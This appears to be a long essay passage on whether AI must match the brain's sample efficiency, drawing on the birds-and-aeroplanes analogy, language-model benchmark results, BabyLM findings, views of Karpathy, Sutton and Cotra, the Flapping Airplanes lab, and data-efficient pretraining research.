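Three-quarters of the cases that come to mind are then successes, although the true rate is one in four. Recalling more cases doesn't fix this, because they will have the same bias. The odds of success among remembered cases equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely people are to remember a success than a failure, which is nine here.

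Comparisons of engineering with nature leave out technologies that hardly anyone tries to build because they look unworkable. Christiano noticed this with artificial organs. A kidney machine can stand beside the bed and draw power from the wall, but a replacement for many other organs would have to fit inside the body, where a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make it useless. He also left out most of what a liver does, because researchers don't understand it well enough to copy it. These omissions are a particular problem for a study of AI, since the dispute is about a natural ability that researchers don't fully understand and that may be hard to copy efficiently.

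Unfinished projects also make the waiting times hard to average. Fusion has no date for useful power, so anyone averaging the waits will be tempted to leave it out, and the average will then cover only finished projects. It is fairer to count fusion as a wait of at least 75 years.

Sceptics' choice of examples is biased too. Fusion is famous because it is late, and Brooks picked the Moon because it suited his argument. A list of fusion, flying cars and the cure for the common cold would be no more representative than one of aeroplanes and submarines.

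The remedy is to choose the problems before looking at the results. AI Impacts' plan came closest to this because it started from a list of tasks, such as jumping, sticking to surfaces and detecting sound, rather than inventions. For each task, the researchers planned to record how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it and then to double it, and how closely the first successful machine resembled the natural design. The published plan has no results, and AI Impacts chose the cases informally even for its finished study of flight. We can't say whether flight was typical until somebody finishes that work.

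## Language models as a test of the analogy

Language models provide a direct test of the possibility claim, without the need for a study of other inventions. They support the claim if they have become more competent than skilled people while still needing large amounts of data to learn.

### How far competence has risen

The steepest rise was in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

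Scores also rose on questions that need expert knowledge from many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the test of that name. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the same test. That model could use software tools, which probably account for some of the rise.

Exam questions have known answers, so a high score shows at most that a model has caught up with the people who wrote the exam. Open problems are a harder test. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, remained open until November 2026, when a proof made with AI settled it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses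 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

The proof and the cryptographic weaknesses support the possibility claim better than any exam score, because AI helped find things that no person is known to have found. They are much less useful for the forecasting claim. Going from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is fast, even compared with the Wrights' three years of work on control, but Shorty's method needs a key variable that passed nature's level shortly beforehand, and people still disagree about what that variable is and whether AI has passed it.

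### Whether learning became more efficient

These results would be weak evidence about inefficient learning if models had meanwhile come to learn as efficiently as people. Nobody has measured this well for the largest models. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers (not the Patel who is Kourabi's co-author), doubts that it has happened. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and he attributes more of models' progress to wider and better data. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also finds the trend unclear in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and lists sample efficiency among the abilities in which AI is still weaker than people.

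More text is unlikely to explain the rise in scores by itself. Training sets have roughly doubled in two years, judging by Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With β at 0.3 in the scaling law, doubling the data removes only about a fifth of the error that data can remove:

1 − 2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.19

Practice on tasks that software can score probably explains more of the rise. Laboratories rarely publish how many attempts a model makes during this practice. If each attempt counts as experience, the models that are best at mathematics may have needed more experience than their predecessors.

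BabyLM, a competition that limits models to the amount of language a child encounters, is still the best controlled comparison. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 32 models. Some of those trained on 100 million words or fewer were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model scores when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

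The same models did worse on GLUE, a set of tasks that require understanding a text, where they all scored below both Llama and people. On a test of everyday knowledge, they barely beat guessing. Progress had also slowed in the main track, where no entry beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers used as a baseline. The baseline's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry averaged 58.4.

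The organisers also tried testing the models by prompting alone, but found that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little text. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the language of one childhood at 0.75 words per token.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) cast doubt on even the good results in grammar. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, they conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. Many of the successful models also had advantages that children lack. A model that reads 100 million words ten times gets a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early rounds defended repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories,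 but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no evidence that this has the same effect.

The training text was also often unlike what a child hears. Only about 19% of the text for the 2024 winner was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech addressed to children. The tests may be too easy as well, since they pair each correct sentence with a wrong version, while a person can judge a sentence on its own. The gap in grammar has narrowed a lot, but it's too soon to say it has closed.

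A model can learn from few words with the help of one trained on many more. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise the competition's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger network and a system that processes text one character at a time, this raised their score 11 points above the baseline. Their entry ranked first in the new multilingual track when they submitted it. Children also learn from people who know more than they do, but no parent has read as much text as the large model, which was trained on trillions of words.

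Other recent work treats the gap as open. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the best score on a test of this kind in English, Dutch or Chinese was 80.75%, on English BLiMP in the track that allows 100 million words. Guessing would give 50%. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces another competition, on learning language from images and other senses, to address the gap between models and infants.

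Models therefore became much more competent while still learning far less efficiently than people, which is what the possibility claim requires. The evidence is strongest for mathematics.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, has applied the analogy to language models. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) writes that developers are summoning "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from the documents people have written, rather than building animals. He suggests that further training might make the ghosts more like animals, but that they might also grow less like animals and still change the world, in which case ghosts would be to animals as planes are to birds.

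Karpathy doesn't use animals as his model for AI because they don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. It inherits most of that ability through evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

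Patel challenged this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away*. He said the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Pretraining, by contrast, seems to pass on knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, since the model also forms circuits for in-context learning. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

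The figure that the BabyLM organisers cite gives Karpathy some support. If the circuits for in-context learning appear after 5 billion tokens, they appear very early in a training run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which covered 33 trillion:

5 billion ÷ 33 trillion ≈ 0.015%

Most of the reading must then serve some other purpose, such as adding facts or refining skills. But these circuits are simple. They help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, and they don't show that it could reason well after reading so little.

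Karpathy's description of language models as ghosts also complicates the analogy, because these ghosts are made of human writing, whereas an aeroplane doesn't need birds to fly. Models become more like planes as they get more of their skill from practice that software can score.

### Sutton's squirrels

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field is going in the wrong direction. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that many language-model researchers quote in support of their approach, he advises researchers to rely on methods that improve with more computing power and to stop building human knowledge into their programs. In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models both an example of the lesson and a counterexample. They improved enormously by using more and more computation to learn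 from the internet, but the internet is finite, and he expects their dependence on it to hold them back.

Sutton wants machines that learn continually from their own experience, as a squirrel does when it works out how to get into a bird feeder. He argues that the world is far too complex for any dataset or simulator to capture. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, gives the example of a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. To write training data for the drone, somebody would first have to work out how it should fly.

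The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies successfully train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulators after comparing them with real roads, and asked why the machine shouldn't make those corrections itself. He makes a good point about cost, but it implies that the method can work where a company can pay for enough engineers.

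Sutton treats animals as a source of inspiration for engineers, not as a model they must copy. He praises language models as a scientific breakthrough but thinks fluent language is at most a quarter of intelligence. In terms of the analogy, he sees learning from experience as like control, which an aeroplane needs, rather than flapping.

The results in mathematics don't settle this dispute, because Sutton makes an exception for fields such as mathematics and Go, where a program can be given the rules that lead from one state to the next. He says that no program has learned its own model of the world and then planned with it, but EfficientZero, the Atari-playing program, did both. In the interview, Javed added the more defensible qualification that no program has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself. A fair test of their view would need tasks whose rules nobody can write down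 beforehand.

### What poor learning on the job costs

Sutton's main complaint is that a language model stops learning once people start to use it, because its weights no longer change. Users can still give it new information in its context, the text it processes, but that doesn't change the weights.

Ilya Sutskever also thinks models lack something basic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes him describing what he would build instead, a "super intelligent 15-year-old" who knows very little but is eager to be taught a job. He reasons that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by continuing to learn.

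This might explain why models do very well on hard tests but their economic effect lags far behind, a puzzle that Sutskever and Patel discuss in the same interview (quoted in Wegner, 2026, *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*). A new employee is often of little use at first and becomes valuable by learning how the firm works, but a model that forgot every correction would not improve in this way.

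Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds the laboratories' behaviour hard to reconcile with forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. They are spending heavily to train one skill after another into their models, an effort he argues would be doomed if a machine that learns like a person were close. But this behaviour is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company unsure when such a learner will arrive has good reason to sell useful skills in the meantime, and it only has to train a skill once for every copy of the model to have it.

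An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast sets out a more general reply. It puts a model's sample efficiency during training at a millionth of a person's, but says that training is a one-time cost shared among billions of sessions. The reading behind a large model looks modest when divided among even a billion:

20 trillion words ÷ 1 billion sessions = 20,000 words per session

On this view, the model only has to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at that. If in-context learning works over long enough periods, the weights may never need to change.

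In his interview with Karpathy, Patel tried to measure the difference between the two kinds of learning. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stores each one in 16 bits, and it read 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

When the same model reads a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of data on it, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights retain per token of training text. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

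The figure of 35 million greatly overstates how much more the model learns from its context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token it reads can supply at most 17 bits of new information. The model computes the rest of the 320 kilobytes using what it learned in training. Dividing 17 by 0.07 gives a factor of about 240. That is still a large difference, and it fits the common experience that a model answers questions about a chapter better when the chapter is in its context.

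A language model can also run out of context. Suppose an employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day for six months, or about 125 working days. That comes to 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens, more than three times what DeepSeek-V4 can handle at once. Good notes could shorten it, but someone or something has to decide on the first day what to leave out, before it's clear what will matter.

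Changing the weights after every conversation would avoid the limit, but Javed explains that updating a whole network on a single example damages much of what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The makers of the coding tool Cursor avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating its model on a large batch. This doesn't help someone who wants to teach a private copy of a model something specific.

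Sutton believes two changes could fix the forgetting. The network would learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The program would also keep adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network loses its initial variety as it trains. Sutton's group has published a version of the second idea, but he and Javed think a large model would have to learn from scratch with the new methods. They hope to have this working in the next couple of years.

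One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast's website argued that for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job limits AI first. In software engineering, the reader said, agents failed to match people who had three hours, typically because the agents were confused or bad at working independently. That diagnosis has held up well for software. By late 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, even though their weights generally stay fixed while they work.

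The same progress counts against part of Karpathy's forecast. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work" as employees and would need about a decade, an estimate he based on intuition from some 15 years in the field. Agents have since become useful for long software tasks much sooner than he suggested. But he also wanted an employee who remembers what you say, and he may still be right that this will take about a decade.

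### Testing Cotra's objection

As Kokotajlo presented it, Cotra's objection is that the jobs most likely to transform the world offer few examples to learn from and slow feedback. If she is right, models that need a lot of data should do best where examples are plentiful or software can check the answers, and worst where neither is true.

| Work | Examples to learn from | Time to check a result | Record by late 2026 |
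| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proof | Many | Minutes, with a proof checker | Tier 4 nearly solved, Riemann hypothesis proved |
| Programming | Very many | Minutes, with automatic tests | Agents often finish a day's work or more |
| Choosing research directions | Few | Months or years | No agreed test |
| Running a company | Few | Years | No agreed test |

The upper half of the table fits her prediction well. The lower half is harder to interpret, because whatever makes a job slow to learn also makes it slow to test whether someone does it well. A company that hired an AI manager today might not know for years whether it had chosen well. Models could be bad at such work, or better at it than anyone has yet shown.

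Kokotajlo challenges critics to show that a property AI lacks is necessary. The results answer part of that challenge, since human sample efficiency wasn't necessary for mathematics. Kokotajlo also makes the stronger claim that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. The table can't support that claim because it has no results for the kinds of work Cotra had in mind.

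Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, has provided something close to an experiment on missing examples. To limit misuse, it removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so most of the improvement survived:

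(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 83%

A model can therefore become good at a task with few direct examples if it has learned enough from related tasks. This weakens Cotra's objection, because managers and generals also use skills that appear in a lot of text. But hacking is unusually close to programming, and a program can immediately check whether an attack has worked. Nobody knows whether reading about companies prepares a model to run one as well as learning to program prepares it to hack. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material.

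Plentiful data isn't always enough, either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, has 544 questions that are easy for people. The team built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The internet has plenty of pictures, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

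A small error rate matters more in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time and doesn't notice its mistakes, it finishes the task correctly only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). At 99.5% per step, it finishes correctly 90% of the time. Software tests catch many such mistakes before they spread, which is another reason models do better at programming than at work nobody can check quickly.

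### Could AI remove the shortage itself?

Forethought accepts much of Cotra's premise but expects AI to overcome this limitation. Today's methods would need huge numbers of examples of every job, but an AI that first became very good at AI research could invent a learning method as sample-efficient as a person's. Forethought argues that such a method would carry over to other work even though a trained network often doesn't. For example, the learning method behind AlphaZero trained networks to master both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess can't play Go.

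Collecting the examples would then be fairly quick. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per job. It thinks AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year, although firms may refuse to share their data and employees may resist being replaced.

Recording more people gives a model more examples, but it doesn't reveal the results of their decisions any sooner. A thousand chief executives filmed for four months would make many decisions, but the results of almost none of the important ones would be known by the end. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes a similar limit that co-author Arvind Narayanan had proposed. A developer has to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before learning from the failure, and people may not want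 to be test subjects in the meantime. Records of past decisions would help, but only where somebody wrote down why they were made.

Cotra's objection could also apply to the plan's first step. Forethought says that code is abundant but that there is much less data showing good research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. It acknowledges that this shortage might significantly delay the automation of AI research. The objection would then apply mainly to one job instead of thousands, and experiments in that job give faster feedback than most companies get.

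Forethought expects AI to have trouble with new inventions even after it matches human researchers. A model is good at using today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them. A method that AI invented last week would have no such literature, so models that need a lot of data might be worse at using it. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because each new method would impose a similar handicap.

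Suppose four successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, the total rises from 22.5 months to about 34, but every advance still comes faster than the one before. The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If it doubled each time, so that the advances took 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought expects better learning methods to shrink the handicap, but says a shortage of computing power could plausibly stop the acceleration.

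## Flapping Airplanes: a laboratory that wants to borrow more from the brain

Some companies are already looking for a more sample-efficient way to learn, without waiting for AI to invent one. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, takes its name from the birds-and-planes analogy. Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith founded it in San Francisco in late 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026 with $180 million from investors. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), it had 11 people at the time and was putting off customers and revenue to concentrate on research. In October, still without a product, it raised another $1 billion at four times January's valuation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*.

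In a February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, the founders compared current AI systems to Boeing 787s and said they weren't trying to build birds. They want a machine in between that keeps the strengths of today's systems and borrows some of the brain's. The lab's name fits poorly with the history of flight, because the inventors of the aeroplane had to give up flapping. Its plan is closer to that of the Wrights, who copied a buzzard's way of balancing and added a propeller.

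The founders call the brain an existence proof because it shows that learning from little data is possible. They also treat it as a floor for what machines might achieve. But the brain shows only that a system can learn language from about 100 million words after evolution has prepared it to do so. Nobody has shown that a network with random starting weights can do the same.

The founders of Flapping Airplanes expect a good design for silicon to look different from a brain because the two have different constraints. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and in that time a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz goes through 1.5 million cycles. But a brain stores what it knows in the connections that do the computing, whereas a graphics chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Wilkes also stressed the difference in materials in 1967, but he concluded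 that animals are usually a misleading guide for engineers, while the founders conclude only that engineers should be selective about what they copy.

### How much less data

The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more sample-efficient than current models. IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on the company's website, says the estimate rests on a person meeting a few billion tokens of text by adulthood. Those figures don't fit together very well. If "a few" means three, the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is:

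33 trillion tokens ÷ 3 billion tokens = 11,000

A few billion tokens is also several times more than Frank's figure for a twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week. Perhaps the company is also giving people credit for skills that models lack. The company's website lists an email address for anyone who disputes the estimate.

The founders are aiming for a 1,000-fold improvement, which would cut the gap from 200,000 childhoods to about 200. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, a rival, Core Automation, is aiming to use 100 times less data, which would cut the gap to about 2,000. Either result would be a huge advance, but a model would still need far more data than a child. The Decoder also reports that Flapping Airplanes is considering new loss functions, which measure the error that training tries to reduce. It may even replace gradient descent,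 the step-by-step procedure that nearly all neural networks use to reduce that error.

Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the lab's approach will work. GV's *Better Wings* predicts that the next leap won't come from a bigger cluster of computers, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* praises the team as one of the best its author has seen, but both firms own part of the company. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* says of founders like these that "it doesn't matter what they're building", which suggests that the firm invested mostly because of the people. A fund can also invest sensibly in a company it expects to fail. If it buys in at a $6 billion valuation and thinks success would make the company worth $600 billion, it breaks even at a 1% chance of success, ignoring the wait and any later dilution of its shares.

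Learning from less data may not make models cheaper to run. Smith told TBPN's interviewers that data-efficient models might even be larger than today's, as the brain suggests. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and a child of 12 has met about 130 million tokens of language:

100 trillion synapses ÷ 130 million tokens ≈ 770,000 synapses per token

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about one parameter for every 214 training tokens. A synapse isn't equivalent to a parameter, and most of the brain's synapses do things other than language, but the difference is so large that Smith's guess seems reasonable.

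By October the company was also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. Stanciuc reports that Asher Spector told Bloomberg that demand for AI would outpace the supply of both chips and data, and that 10% more performance per chip would be extremely valuable. Faster chips don't improve sample efficiency by themselves, but they would help a laboratory that plans to make up for missing data with computing power. Researchers have published work on how far that can go.

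### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. They therefore asked how to train the best possible model on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which is about 150 million words, or one and a half childhoods' worth.

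The obvious approach is to make the network bigger and train it on the same text repeatedly. This works until the network overfits, meaning it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. With the usual settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues fixed this with weight decay. At every step of training, weight decay shrinks each of the network's weights slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. A quirk of one sentence rarely does that, but a regularity of English does. Developers usually set the strength of the decay at 0.1, and the best value for the largest networks turned out to be 3.2. With that change, and with eight to 16 passes through the text, bigger networks kept improving. Their prediction error, L, followed a simple formula, with N the number of parameters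 in billions:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Even an infinitely large network would therefore get no lower than 3.43. To get below that, the team trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. The networks start from different random weights and are trained on the text in different orders, so they probably learn different patterns. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the formula predicts for a single network of any size.

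| Method | Lowest projected error | Projected data saving | Saving measured with actual models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated passes, usual weight decay | 3.75 (measured) | none | none |
| Repeated passes, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensembles with strong weight decay | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The measured saving of 3.75 times took five networks of 1.4 billion parameters. That is very expensive compared with the cheapest sensible way to train on so little text, which is to pass once through it with a network of about 10 million parameters. Each member is 140 times as large, and the team's rule of thumb gives it 16 passes:

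140 × 16 × 5 ≈ 11,000 times the computation

The standard method in the table also uses large networks and repeated passes, so the increase in computation over that method is much smaller. If computing power really does grow fourfold a year while the supply of text hardly grows, developers could provide an 11,000-fold increase in computation in about seven years.

Running five or eight networks for every answer would also take a lot of computation. The team avoided this with distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one. An ensemble of eight networks wrote new text, and a single network of 300 million parameters learned from a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run. More surprisingly, a network could teach a new network of the same design to outperform it. Mixing in the original text seems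 to have prevented the decline that other researchers have seen when models learn from their own output.

The most impressive result is in mathematics. Kim and colleagues gave a Llama model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens averaged 39.2%, so the team calculates that the ensemble needed 17.5 times less data. But the larger run used its designers' original settings, and smaller batches and repeated text alone had raised the average of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. A well-tuned run on all the text might have scored higher than the ensemble. The team's figure also leaves out the vast amount of other text on which the Llama model had already been trained.

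None of this is close to 1,000-fold. Even if the projected saving of 5.17 times held, the founders would need about four advances of that size, each multiplying the last. The scaling law makes the distance clearer. In these experiments, the error that more data could remove shrinks as the amount of data to the power 0.235 or so:

5.17^(−0.235) ≈ 0.68

1,000^(−0.235) ≈ 0.20

The best published method here removes about a third of that error without new data, but a 1,000-fold saving would require removing four-fifths of it. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to persist with more text, because the fitted curves fall at nearly the same rate. But they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 20,000 times as many.

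### What biology might add

The success of convolutional networks in computer vision is an argument for studying brains, unlike that of weight decay and ensembles, which come from statistics and machine learning. The design of convolutional networks is partly based on experiments on the visual systems of cats. They apply the same small detector to every part of an image, so a network that has learned to spot an eye in one corner can spot one anywhere. A detector that covers three pixels by three needs nine weights for a black-and-white picture, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 picture needs 40,000.

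In 2020 Google researchers compared convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which starts with much less of the structure borrowed from animals. The transformer did worse after training on 1.3 million images but better after training on about 300 million. The borrowed structure was therefore valuable when images were scarce but unnecessary once there were enough. This is a very direct test of whether more data can replace a feature of the brain, at least for recognising pictures.

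In a 2023 paper, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, made a broader case for research that combines neuroscience and AI, which they call NeuroAI. They reject the usual birds-and-planes analogy, partly because early aviators did study birds. Their more important objection is that many AI researchers are trying to match people, whereas aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match birds. Engineers who wanted an aircraft to fly through a dense forest and land on a branch would be wise to study closely how birds do it.

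The builders of the perching robot did just that, so the objection is a good one when someone wants the animal's own skill. It is weaker when a customer wants a proof or a working program and doesn't care whether the machine can do the other things people can.

Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave as well as the real one. The test might require an artificial beaver to build a dam or an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. They argue that animal skills are the right foundation because people share most of their machinery for perceiving and moving with other animals and added language only recently. The paper also calls for more funding for such research, which many of its authors would be well placed to receive. Since 2023, models have proved new theorems without being able to do anything a squirrel does. Mathematics evidently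 didn't require animal skills, though they may still be the best starting point for a robot.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people also look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining gives a model whatever text comes next. The commenter therefore expects that training a model on its own attempts would reduce the data it needs. Laboratories already use this kind of training heavily in fields where software can check the answers.

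### Is a plane more like a bird or a blimp?

How much engineers seem to have copied from birds depends on the comparison. An aeroplane looks alien next to a bird, but it looks like a large bird next to a blimp, an airship that is little more than a bag of light gas with engines. Birds and aeroplanes are both heavier than air, stay up by driving curved wings forward, and drop if they fly too slowly. A blimp floats because it weighs less than the air it displaces. Helium lifts about a kilogram per cubic metre, so a fully loaded 747 of 397 tonnes would need a bag of nearly 400,000 cubic metres to float, twice the volume of the *Hindenburg*.

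Language models are neural networks, so they likewise resemble the brain more than the computer that won at chess in 1997 did. That computer searched through moves using rules that people had mostly written. Someone who cites aeroplanes as proof that AI can ignore the brain is therefore comparing a machine that is fairly like a bird with one that is somewhat like a brain.

Aircraft that owed nothing to birds came first. Balloons carried people in 1783, and an airship took paying passengers across the Atlantic in 1928, eleven years before aeroplanes did so on a regular schedule. Airships then lost nearly all their business to aeroplanes, which are more like birds. They lost because they were slow, huge and easily damaged by storms, so their decline doesn't prove that resembling nature is an advantage in itself. But it does show that people had a choice of ways to fly, and that the one that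 owed nothing to birds was not the best for most purposes.

Aircraft makers still borrow from birds. In 2019 Airbus flew AlbatrossOne, a small remote-controlled aircraft whose wing-tips swing freely on hinges. An albatross can lock its wings to soar for long distances and unlock them when it meets a gust, and Airbus wanted something similar for airliners. Longer wings save fuel because the drag that comes from producing lift falls with the square of the wingspan. For a span 10% longer:

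1 − 1/1.1² ≈ 17%

That kind of drag is perhaps two-fifths of an airliner's total in cruise, so the overall saving is about 7%. But a longer wing is also a longer lever, so a gust bends it harder at the root, which must then be made stronger and heavier. A hinged tip gives way to the gust and passes on much less of the force.

AlbatrossOne was a flapping aeroplane, although the wind caused the flapping. It is a good precedent for going back to nature for ideas after a technology already works, but a discouraging one for the size of the gain, since Airbus sought a few per cent and Flapping Airplanes wants a factor of 1,000. Flapping Airplanes can fairly answer that learning methods may have far more room to improve than airliners do.

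### Where efficiency would be necessary

Better sample efficiency could be worth billions by making models cheaper to train or quicker to adapt, even if it doesn't determine whether they can surpass people. Similarly, airlines would gladly pay for a 7% fuel saving, though they flew for decades without one. That potential value is enough to justify the company's October thesis about short supplies of chips and data. Asher Spector has gone further, blaming models' poor data efficiency for the difficulty of fitting AI into the economy. On that account, better efficiency is closer to a requirement. In Forethought's view, developers could automate AI research without it, but may well need it to automate many of the jobs that come afterward.

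Whether a task requires more efficient learning depends on how many examples today's methods need and how many exist. Suppose a model needs 50,000 scans to learn to recognise a rare disease, and doctors know of 500 patients. The developer then needs a method that can learn from a hundredth of the data, and money can't produce more patients. Training on more common diseases might reduce the 50,000, just as Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking skill without the hacking material. If that brought the number down to 2,000, a method with the savings Kim and colleagues project would cover the remaining fourfold gap.

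Robotics is a less clear case. The largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*, but people have left no comparable record of what their hands feel and do. A child of 12 has been awake for about 55,000 hours. If robots needed 200,000 childhoods of experience, as language models do, a fleet of 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would take about 190 years to collect the 11 billion hours. If they needed a thousandth as much, it would take about ten weeks.

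A million robots could get that much practice in about two years without learning any more efficiently. But nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful, and making them useful may require the data from that practice. A developer could start with simple warehouse jobs, or use simulators and videos of people at work, and nobody knows whether robots would need nearly that much practice. Efficient learning might let developers build useful robots sooner and for less money.

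Wars and financial crises are harder for a machine to learn about, because nobody can produce more of them on demand. But people have few examples too. Economists who have spent their careers studying the same few dozen crises still disagree about what caused them, so a machine wouldn't have to learn very well from those crises to do better.
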